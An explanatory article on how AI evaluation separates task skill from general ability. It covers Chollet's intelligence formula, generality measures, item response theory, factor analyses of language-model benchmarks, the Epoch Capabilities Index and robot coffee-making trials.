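# Task Performance and General Ability in AI Systems

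## What is the difference between performing a task and having an ability?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do a task well without having the general ability that a person would need to do it. For example, a program that has learned from many labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs can sort new photographs of them correctly, but it can do nothing else. A robot that can make a cup of coffee in any kitchen needs a more general ability. It has to find the mugs, the coffee and whatever machine the household owns, and its builders can't list in advance everything it will meet, because kitchens differ in ways they never thought of. Both examples appear in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a paper by Google researcher François Chollet that supplies much of the vocabulary for distinguishing task performance from general ability.

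A *task* is a problem that comes with a way of scoring the answers, such as a game of chess, an exam question, or a piece of paid work. Its definition can settle much of the problem in advance. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for robots, one task includes making a cup of coffee, but the cup and beans are already at the machine, and the description lists the steps from placing the cup under the outlet to taking it away full. *Skill* is how well a system does on one given task. An *ability* is whatever lets a system do well across a range of tasks, including ones that are new to the system and that its makers did not foresee. A robot could have perfect skill at the coffee task and still be unable to make coffee in a different kitchen.

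A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems on which researchers compare systems. *Training data* are the examples, such as the classifier's labelled photographs, that a system learns from before it is tested. A *language model* is a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, and newer ones also take in images. An *agent* is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, adjusting to the results of each. It might run programs, search the web or move a robot's arms.

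### Two old views of what AI is for

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, described AI in 1968 as building machines "capable of performing tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". On this view the field has a list of tasks to get through, and it succeeds each time a machine performs one of them. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, called it "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", which leaves open what counts as intelligent. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, offered a version that avoids the word: AI is about getting machines to do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". (Chollet quotes this as a paraphrase of McCarthy. Hernández-Orallo himself presents it as going further than McCarthy did.)

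AI's progress is much clearer when judged by tasks than by intelligence. Hernández-Orallo found the progress on tasks impressive: machines overtook most people at calculation in the nineteenth century, at chess in the 1990s and at speech recognition in the 2000s. But researchers could not agree whether machines had become any more intelligent in fifty years, apart from gains in computing power, and he knew of no test in use that could settle the question.

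Minsky's definition is appealing largely because of its last words, "if done by humans". Nobody is born knowing chess, so, as Chollet points out, a strong human player must have learned it with an ability that could also be used to learn many other things. A machine can acquire the same skill in a different way, so we can't infer from its skill that it has this broader ability. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Hernández-Orallo thinks it is fair to say that the research team beat him with the help of a powerful computer.

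AI researchers have long complained that critics move the goalposts. Once a program can do something, critics say that doing it was never really thinking, a pattern known as the "AI effect". Chollet replies that the intelligence lay in the work of the people who wrote a chess program, rather than in the program itself, which is a product of that work.

### Testing the task or testing the ability

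Hernández-Orallo's split between task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation follows from the two views. Task-oriented evaluation starts from a set of problems that somebody has specified. The usual score is an average:

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system, $M$ the set of problems, $p(\mu)$ the weight of each problem $\mu$, and $\mathbb{E}[R(\pi, \mu)]$ the system's expected result on that problem. For the cat-and-dog classifier, $M$ is a collection of photographs. If every photograph has the same weight and each right answer earns 1, $\Phi$ is the fraction that the classifier gets right. $\Phi$ measures performance only on $M$, so if $M$ contains no photographs taken at night, a high $\Phi$ is poor evidence that the classifier can tell cats from dogs in the dark.

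Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. Those tasks require the ability, but it may not be enough for any one of them. Driving, for example, requires spatial ability, but many people with excellent spatial ability cannot drive. An ability also cannot be observed directly. Psychologists treat it as a construct, which they posit to explain results on many tasks, and they use those tasks to measure it.

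The right evaluation depends on what people want from the system. Chollet considers a measure of task performance appropriate if, and only if, the system's sole purpose is to handle the task as first specified. Hernández-Orallo finds many such cases in engineering, medicine and military equipment. A program that looks for tumours in scans, for example, does not need unrelated skills. He wants tests of ability for household robots, digital assistants and artificial pets, because their owners will use them in ways that no designer listed.

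Specialised systems may also need general abilities. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) point out in *Just aware enough*, a paper on evaluating awareness in machines, that many specialised systems work in changing surroundings, among people and other machines. A swarm of firefighting drones has one job but could hardly do it without some more general abilities. They grant that a task score is enough for some tightly constrained tasks, but they object to assuming this by default, since evaluators may then collect isolated successes and learn little about how the system behaves when something goes wrong. The objection seems sound, and it makes the choice of evaluation depend less on whether a system is specialised than on how much its surroundings can vary.

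### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet grades systems by how far they can generalise, which he informally defines as handling situations that differ from earlier ones. In *system-centric* generalisation, the situation only has to be new to the system. In *developer-aware* generalisation, it must also be new to the developers, so the system gets no credit for knowledge they built in.

At the bottom of the scale, where systems do not generalise, a program can perform a task perfectly without having any ability. For example, a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible position plays perfectly, but its author has already covered every board, so it never faces any uncertainty that would require it to generalise.

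*Local generalisation*, or robustness, means handling new examples of a known task, as the cat-and-dog classifier does. Chollet's version takes colour images of 150 by 150 pixels, and it can classify images it has never seen because they resemble the many it learned from. He describes this as adaptation to "known unknowns", because the details of the next photograph are unknown but it will be a small photograph of a cat or a dog. In his judgement, machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, had dealt with this kind of generalisation from the 1950s up to the time he was writing.

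*Broad generalisation*, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a whole category of related tasks and surroundings "without further human intervention", including situations that the creators could not have foreseen. Examples are a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen and a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could drive. The unforeseen situations are "unknown unknowns", because no one can list all the ways in which a kitchen or a road might be odd. Chollet compares this level to human ability in a single area of life, such as housework or driving. In 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had reached it.

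*Extreme generalisation* means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before, in any of a wide range of domains. The only examples Chollet could give were humans and possibly some other intelligent species. People fly aircraft and write software, for example, although their evolutionary history did not prepare them for either. He reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation over the tasks within human experience, and he does not consider ability at every possible task a reasonable goal.

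The scale matches how psychologists arrange human mental abilities, with skill at particular tasks at the bottom, broad abilities above it and general intelligence at the top. Local generalisation corresponds to skill, and ability in the full sense starts with broad generalisation.

### The coffee test and human help

The coffee test goes back to 2007, when, as Gunz (2026) recounts in *The robot coffee test*, Steve Wozniak, one of the founders of Apple, said that no robot would ever manage to make coffee. Robots have since made coffee, and the way they did it shows why Chollet's definition needs the words "without further human intervention".

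In January 2024 a humanoid robot from the US company Figure put a capsule into a coffee machine, closed the lid and pressed a button. *Is this the 'ChatGPT moment' for robots* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reports that its only training was ten hours of camera input of people doing the same thing. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, saw this as a path to "every use case" by collecting human data for coffee, laundry or warehouse work and training a system on it. A robot trained this way might in time do hundreds of chores, but people would have to collect data and train it again for each new one. The robot and the company together would cover the full range of chores, with the company doing the adapting.

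People can also build their help into a machine in advance. Hernández-Orallo describes a "big-switch" robot that recognises whether it is facing a chess board or a bridge table and then runs the matching program. People can also help while the machine is working. Neo, a household humanoid that the company 1X launched in October 2025, had a person off to the side steering it, according to NDTV's *Robots Pour Cocktails And Run Marathons, But Still Can't Multitask* (2026). Someone who saw only the finished tasks could easily credit any of these machines with adaptability that came from people.

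Other robots have come closer to what Wozniak had in mind. The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges* describes a coffee-making robot arm from Edinburgh that looks for a mug by working out how to open drawers with mechanisms it has never encountered. In September 2026 Figure reported trials of a new system, Helix 2.5, on three chores (tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds) in 30 homes around San Francisco where the company had collected no data. The robot completed the whole chore in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an otherwise identical system without the initial training on Figure's large collection of human behaviour. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that nobody adjusted the system between homes and that any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. However, Figure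 tested only those three chores and had trained the robot for each of them with data from elsewhere. The robot can therefore do familiar chores in new homes without help, if not yet reliably, but still needs its engineers to train it for a new chore.

A system from Stanford and Caltech depends less on training for each chore. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's model GPT Astra to a humanoid robot and had it explore a kitchen it had never seen. They then asked it to do chores such as gathering up the coffee bags and throwing away the spoiled milk and juice. The model had no training data from that kitchen. It chose the order of actions from a library of ready-made movements, such as walking to a spot, grasping, placing and opening a drawer. The evidence is still thin. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, the team has shown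 two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, the robot pauses for a long time while the model computes, and its finger motors overheat. Making coffee would probably require movements outside the library, such as pouring or pressing a button, and a person would have to add them.

### Two marks of ability

An ability differs from a stock of skills primarily in that it generalises to whole categories of related tasks, including unforeseen ones, without more work by people. Generalisation is also central to Chollet's account of intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The Helix trials show that asking whether a system generalises requires specifying the range of situations, since the answer for unfamiliar bedrooms differs from the answer for unfamiliar chores.

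Ability also shows in the choice of new tasks. In every example so far, somebody else set the task, as when a person wanted coffee and the robot made it. But people also find tasks for themselves. Someone who has learned to make coffee may wonder about roasting the beans, try it, and become interested in ovens after burning a batch. Researchers call this open-endedness, meaning that a system continues to produce or take on tasks that are new and can be learned from. (Chollet uses "open-ended" more loosely, for systems that can handle entirely new tasks, whoever sets them.) A system could have the first mark of ability without this one if it solved whatever tasks people gave it but did nothing when left alone.

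### Success without ability, and failure despite it

A system can fail at a task it has the ability to do, or succeed at one without having the ability. Meertens and colleagues use a distinction that the psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied to machines, between competence, the knowledge that a system has, and performance, how it uses that knowledge on one occasion. A system can succeed without the competence because it has memorised the answers or because the test has a loophole. Meertens and colleagues therefore reserve the word "ability" for success that is reliable across a range of conditions and is not a coincidence.

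A system can also fail at a task it is competent to do, because its equipment or the test conditions hinder it. Robocurve, a non-profit that tests AI models on robots, had Astra direct a pair of physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. The testers then gave it control software that let it change the speed of the arms and send several commands in a row without a new model response for each one. With this software, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports that the model and the number of times it could be called were the same in both tests. Ten attempts is a small sample, but someone who saw only the first ten would probably have blamed the model for all five failures.

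## How can an ability be measured apart from a score?

Suppose ten puzzles run from difficulty 1, the easiest, to difficulty 10. System A solves puzzles 1 to 5 and fails the rest, while system B solves 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. Both score 50%. A will probably solve a new puzzle of difficulty 3 and fail a new one of difficulty 8. B's results barely help predict how it would do on either, because B failed puzzle 3 but solved 4, and failed puzzle 8 but solved 9.

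*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) compares two entries to the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs look for rewards in a simulated arena. The two programs, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close, and its limits beyond that were predictable. The reward's size and distance barely predicted Sparklemotion's results, and it did better when the reward was on its left, which should make no difference. Juohmaru would be the safer choice for most purposes, although the success rates give no reason to prefer it.

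An average also depends on which tasks the testers included. In another example from *Not a Number*, an agent finds its way to a reward in 50 of 100 trials. If the testers add 1,000 trials in which the reward is straight ahead, and the agent passes them all, its success rate rises from 50% to 95%, yet it is no better at finding its way. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, recommends reporting a property of the system instead, such as the size of the largest maze it can reliably solve. Adding hundreds of small mazes to the test would not change that figure.

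### Success against difficulty

Few real systems solve everything up to a certain size and nothing larger. Test designers therefore use an S-shaped curve. It comes from *item response theory*, a set of statistical methods that place the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people who answer them on one scale:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}))}$$

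Here $P(\text{success})$ is the chance that a system succeeds on a given task, and exp is the exponential function. When a task's difficulty equals the system's ability, the chance is one half. The number $a$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get harder.

A reasonable estimate of system A's ability is 5.5, halfway between the hardest puzzle it solved and the easiest it failed. With a slope of $a = 2$, its chance of solving a puzzle of difficulty 4 is $1/(1+\exp(-3))$, or about 95%. At difficulty 7 it is $1/(1+\exp(3))$, or about 5%. A system with the same ability but a slope of $a = 0.2$ has chances of 57% and 43%, so its results would look about as haphazard as B's. Both systems have an expected score of exactly 50% over the ten puzzles. An estimate of ability is therefore incomplete without the slope, which determines how reliably the estimate predicts results on individual puzzles.

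### Generality as a separate quantity

The variance of a system's results might seem a natural way to measure how evenly it performs. It does not work for tasks that a system simply passes or fails, because the average then fixes the variance. A and B both have a variance of 0.25. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, a set of research notes, gets round this by bringing in difficulty. Let $s(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that a system does acceptably. Then

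$$C=\int_0^\infty s(h)\,dh, \qquad z=\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,s(h)\,dh-C^2}, \qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{z}$$

The system's ability, $C$, is the area under its curve. The *spread*, $z$, is zero if the system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, and grows as the system misses easier tasks while solving harder ones. Generality, $\gamma$, is one divided by the spread.

For example, suppose that half the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10 are verbal and half are spatial. One system solves all tasks of both kinds up to difficulty 5. Its ability is 5, its spread is $\sqrt{25-25}=0$, and its generality is infinite. A specialist solves every verbal task up to difficulty 10 and no spatial tasks. Its ability is also 5, but its spread is $\sqrt{50-25}=5$, so its generality is 0.2. Generality measures how evenly a system succeeds on tasks of equal difficulty, so a perfectly general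 system solves either all or none of the tasks at each level.

A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has zero spread, so by this measure it is as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 9. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) accepts that even an agent that is terrible at every task is completely general. This sounds wrong because "general" is a compliment in everyday speech. But the measure separates a system's level of ability from how evenly it performs across tasks, so calling a system general is not informative unless its level is also given.

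The area under the curve depends on the difficulty scale, so it changes if testers stretch the scale, for instance by switching to logarithms. Hernández-Orallo allows testers to derive difficulty either from features of the tasks or from how a population of test-takers performs. In the second case, the same system can get a different result when the population changes.

### Rating tasks by their demands

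A single scale of difficulty is also crude, since a long calculation and a subtle joke can be hard for different reasons. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 scales instead. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A written guide for each scale describes the levels from 0 to "5 or more". OpenAI's GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is full agreement.

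The team then gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success rate against demand on each scale. To isolate one kind of demand, they included a question at each level only if its other demands were no higher than that level. A model has an ability of 4 on a scale if it has a 50% chance of correctly answering questions of level 4.

The 2025 preprint of the same paper gives a toy example. A system with four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 in the second ability and the system has only level 2. The published version applies this to a small model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, have demands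 of only 2, 1 and 0 for these abilities, and the model got 90.5% of them right. The demands in the hard part of OlymMATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems, are around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model got 13.3% right. Someone who tested it on only one of these benchmarks might have concluded that it could reason mathematically, or that it could not, whereas the ability profile gives the level at which its reasoning starts to fail.

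The scales also help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate the chance of success on a question from its demand ratings and from how easily someone could guess the answer. They measured how often a question the model got right had a higher estimate than one it got wrong, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The program scored 0.84 on new questions from tasks in its training data, 0.81 on tasks that were not in that data, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks that were not in it. Using the model's average accuracy as the estimate for every question would score 0.5.

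A stronger competing method was a language model trained to predict success from the text of each question. It did as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on unseen ones. The demand ratings were only slightly better there, but people can also understand them.

The unseen tasks were new to the predictor, but the language models' training data may well have included similar ones. The study therefore shows that testers can predict where a model will succeed, but not that the model generalises to tasks unlike those in its training data. It also covers only text, and its strongest model was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. Very few of the questions are at level 5 or above, so testing today's models this way would require harder questions and probably higher levels. *Scales++* (2025) reuses the scales to choose small sets of test questions that are cheaper to run.

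### The general factor

Another approach, *factor analysis*, needs no ratings of the tasks. It uses a table of results, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test, to find tests whose results rise and fall together. From these patterns it estimates a few hidden quantities, called factors, from which one could roughly reconstruct the whole table. If one factor is enough, a single number describes each test-taker, and each test has a weight that shows how closely its results follow that number. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others. He called the factor behind all his tests *g*, for general intelligence. In people, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test performance.

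Language models show the same pattern more strongly. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the results of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Part of this difference may come from the tests, because many had hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces random error, and none tested spatial ability, so they were more alike than a full set of human intelligence tests. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only "artificial general achievement", meaning knowledge and skills the models have already acquired.

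A single factor does not always explain models' scores well. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors, corresponding roughly to comprehension, reasoning and next-word prediction, fitted the data better than one and together accounted for 82% of the variance. Models given extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting words (−0.50), which is hard to explain with a single ability. However, the sample was small and the statistical model fitted the data rather poorly. The models in both studies are also old by now, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that the studies found different numbers of factors.

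### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the maximum and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. It therefore compresses results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which links old and new benchmarks on a single scale.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates ability using the S-shaped curve from item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. Each model has an ability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates, yet the estimated abilities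 rise roughly in a straight line over time.

The scale has no natural zero. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI models, explains that it is fixed by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and it scores about 137. Epoch AI has found that the top score has risen 14 points a year since that release, compared with 6 for models without that kind of training. OpenAI's o3, which followed in April 2025, scores about 147.

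An index value also corresponds to an expected score on each benchmark. GPT-5 mini, for example, has a value of 142, and Epoch AI lists its scores as 78% on practice problems for a US school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set. A single ability accounts for both scores once the difficulty of the benchmarks is known, although the raw percentages look like those of a good model and a poor one.

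A single number still leaves out a good deal. The ADeLe team, the group behind Zhou and colleagues' demand scales, objects that the index has only one dimension and that its scale shifts as models and benchmarks are added. The team is promoting a rival method, but both points follow from how the index works. The index is useful for following the field as a whole, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular model can do a particular job.

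### What a common factor leaves unexplained

A factor describes differences within a population, so it can miss an ability that everyone has. If every model in a study writes grammatical English, grammar can't explain why some score higher than others, and factor analysis will not find it. The ADeLe team notes that the same is true of an ability that nearly every model lacks. The strength of the factor also varies between groups. Hernández-Orallo reports that Spearman found an average correlation of 0.78 between tests among people of low ability, but only 0.47 among people of normal ability.

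An individual system can score high on the general factor without being general. Hernández-Orallo compares an agent that scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on each of five tasks with one that scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. Both average 0.8 and could have similar scores on a general factor, but the second has a gap its user would want to know about.

The correlations may partly reflect model size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of adjustable values in a model. Age is another possible cause, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested this with 19 models on five benchmarks. The main component, which is similar to a general factor, accounted for 90% of the variance. It still accounted for 77% after he removed the steady improvement over time, so age explains only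 part of the pattern. Among the newest models it accounted for only 64%, but that group contained just four models, tested on four benchmarks. Shared training data could explain more of the pattern, since most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text.

Krakauer also subtracted the main component from the scores and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation underneath the general pattern, but arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average. All five benchmarks have about equal weight in the component, so the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school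 word problems with programming.

Even a strong factor that survived all these checks could come from many mechanisms rather than one. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test might draw on many small, separate processes. Any two tests would then share some of these processes, so their scores would correlate even without a general ability. Correlations across finished models cannot rule this out. Experiments that changed one thing in training and measured which abilities changed as a result would be better evidence.

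Researchers can still reasonably treat an ability as real, just as physicists treat gravity as real though they observe only its effects. Burden proposes that such a concept is justified if researchers agree on what it means and if the tests for it measure what they are meant to measure. The second condition includes predicting results on other tests.

Chollet thinks human intelligence is general in the same limited way as physical fitness. Physical abilities, like cognitive ones, form a hierarchy with a general factor at the top, and bodies that evolved for a particular way of life can play the piano or swim the English Channel. But they are still specialised, since a human would die almost anywhere in the universe. A factor drawn from benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge is just as limited in scope, and it gives little indication of whether a system could make coffee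 in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the hidden ability. They imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for a fixed list of sports and fails at the one left off it. The second looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds that no such quantity can meet the conflicting demands of all three sports. The third aims for good performance across the range of sports and succeeds. Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure generality rather than intelligence. However, they assume much of this conclusion by stipulating that the sports conflict. Another possible reply, based on Burden's criterion, is that a hidden ability is worth assuming if it helps to predict results on untried tasks.

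Their definitions of generality have a more serious problem. One is average performance over all tasks, and the paper itself goes on to argue that an average can't distinguish systems with different curves. The other is again one divided by a spread, but with a different formula from Hernández-Orallo's:

$$S^2=\int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,s(h)\,dh$$

where $\bar h$ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves. For a system that solves everything up to difficulty 5, this gives a generality of about 0.31. For one that solves everything up to difficulty 10, it gives about 0.11, so the abler system counts as less general although it can do everything the other can. Hernández-Orallo's spread is zero for both systems, and his separate figure for ability records the difference between them.

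## Why does a high score not prove general ability?

Difficulty curves, ability profiles and general factors are all based on a finished system's results and don't account for how the system acquired its skills. Chollet's main argument is that this history matters, because machines can reach high scores in ways that people can't.

Chess shows that a program can do well at a task without general ability. In 1973 Allen Newell, a pioneer of both AI and cognitive psychology, listed the abilities that human chess players use: reasoning, search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a program would need the same abilities to play well. Deep Blue played well without most of them, by searching through possible moves using chess knowledge that its makers had put in. They could not apply the machine, or what they learned from building it, to anything except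 similar board games.

A person can use general abilities to learn chess, but the researchers were wrong to conclude from this that chess requires them. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range.

### Buying skill with knowledge or data

Developers can "buy" skill for a system, as Chollet puts it, with built-in knowledge or training data. If an engineer works out how to solve one type of IQ test question and writes the solution as a program, the program will answer every question of that type correctly, but Chollet considers it no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof. Thomas Evans did this in the 1960s, when he worked out how to solve geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests and wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved them.

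Using data to improve a program's skill requires even less insight. For example, a table could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and takes the action stored there. With enough samples, this *nearest-neighbour* lookup could "solve" any game for which developers can generate unlimited data. More samples raise the score, but they do not help the program with situations unlike those in the table. Developers would have to fill another table for the program to play another game.

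A lookup table needs samples close to every situation it might have to handle, so it works best where data are easy to get. A game simulator can generate unlimited samples, while driving on real roads provides a limited number. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a system to learn to drive by copying examples. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a game with a simulator than in a task where practice is scarce and situations vary.

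In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, produced systems much like lookup tables. His argument doesn't depend on that judgement. He allowed that such systems might later prove capable of stronger generalisation, but said that high skill after unlimited training could not show that they were.

Companies still buy training material one skill at a time. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes hundreds of experts producing example answers, marking schemes and explanations for each skill a model is to learn. The industry that supplies this material earns billions of dollars a year. If a model trained this way edits documents well, that does not show whether it could learn another office job without a similar effort. It might be able to, since a system can be heavily trained and also generalise well.

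### New to the system, or new to its makers as well

A test of generalisation has to specify whether the tasks must be new to the system alone or also to its developer. The IQ program generalises in the system-centric sense because the particular question is new to it. But the engineer has studied that type of question and put the solution into the program, so the result shows no developer-aware generalisation. To assess this second kind, Chollet suggests treating the developer as part of the system.

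This is why he thinks a benchmark with more tasks still tests skill rather than ability. If developers know the tasks, they can prepare for each one. Randomly generated game levels have a similar weakness. Each level may be new, but developers who have the level-generating program can produce as many practice levels as they like. A test of developer-aware generalisation needs *held-out tasks*, which the testers keep from both the system and its developers.

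### Chollet's formula

Chollet also expressed the argument as a formula that measures how efficiently a system turns information into skill. The formula uses *shortest-program length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length $H(s)$ of the shortest computer program that outputs a string of symbols $s$. A trillion zeros have a short program because a simple loop can print them, but a trillion random digits almost certainly need a long one because they have no pattern. $H(s_1|s_2)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s_1$ when given $s_2$ as an input that doesn't count toward the program's length.

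The formula separates a learner from the *skill program* that it produces. In chess, for example, the learner might be a training method and the skill program the finished player. The skill program has to handle the test situations without further help from the learner. Let $Sol$ be the shortest skill program that performs a task well enough. Chollet then measures three quantities as fractions of the length of $Sol$:

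$$P=\frac{H(Sol)-H(Sol\,|\,L_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

$$E=\frac{1}{H(Sol)}\sum_t\big[H(Sol\,|\,L_t)-H(Sol\,|\,L_t,d_t)\big]$$

$$G=\frac{H(Sol\,|\,Train,L_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

*Priors*, $P$, are the part of the solution that the learner $L_0$ contains before training. *Experience*, $E$, is the relevant new information the learner receives during training. At step $t$, the learner is $L_t$ and the data it receives is $d_t$. *Generalisation difficulty*, $G$, is the part of the solution still missing given both the original learner and $Train$, the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

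The intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is then

$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T\in \text{scope}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_C p(C)\,\frac{G}{P+E}\right]$$

Here $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on task $T$, and $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as good enough. $C$ is a possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p(C)$ is its probability. A system that reaches the required skill in only half of its possible courses of training therefore scores lower than one that always does.

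Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task. System A starts with 0.8 of the solution, receives another 0.1 in training, and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.1. Its ratio is $0.1/(0.8+0.1)$, or about 0.11. System B starts with 0.1, receives 0.3, and faces a difficulty of 0.6, so its ratio is $0.6/(0.1+0.3)=1.5$. A test of skill would rank them equal, but B's contribution to the formula is 13.5 times as large.

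Built-in knowledge lowers the ratio by increasing the denominator and by limiting generalisation difficulty, because the learner doesn't have to work out the parts of the solution it already has. With priors of 0.8, the difficulty can be at most about 0.2, so A's ratio could not rise much above 0.25 even if it needed no experience. Deep Blue is an extreme case because nearly the whole solution was built in, which left almost no generalisation difficulty.

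The shortest program that does perfectly in training can still fail later. Chollet gives an example with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and the point 0.15 is labeled "true". A very short program fits both by labeling only points above zero "true", but it gets the next point wrong, because −0.1 is also "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right, because it kept information that it didn't need in training but needed for the new point.

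Chollet's verbal definition of generalisation difficulty does not match his formula. He describes it as the fraction of the solution "explained" by the training program, but the formula gives the fraction left unexplained. The formula fits the rest of the paper. If the training program already works in the test, none of the solution is left unexplained, and Chollet says the difficulty is then zero.

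### Objections to the formula

Nobody can calculate this formula for a real system because no program can compute, for every string, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence* that no program can even estimate that length to within a fixed margin.

The lengths also depend on the programming language. Chollet notes that changing the language alters them by at most a constant, but Gurevich replies that a constant can greatly change a ratio. If the missing part of a solution takes 1 bit and the whole solution takes 100, the generalisation difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. For a solution of 100 bits, the same change would reduce B's advantage over A from 13.5 times to 2.25 times. Gurevich accepts that evaluators could agree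 on one language with as little built-in information as possible, but their choice would still affect the results.

Chollet agrees that fully measuring a system's priors would generally be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. They should face the same tasks and have to reach the same level of skill, and the more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience to do so. This is sensible advice for designing tests, but it uses the formula as a guide rather than a measurement. Gurevich also thinks the mathematics serves mainly as inspiration. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes Chollet's latest test, simplifies further by counting the actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment and comparing that number with people's.

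Someone also has to choose the scope and decide how much each task is worth. Chollet calls these choices subjective. He wants to measure human-like intelligence, so he gives no value to tasks that have no place in human life, and he says other definitions may be valid for other purposes. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the narrower worry that tests based on the definition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The formula allows any scope, so this is a problem with the tests, but it limits what a high score on them can prove.

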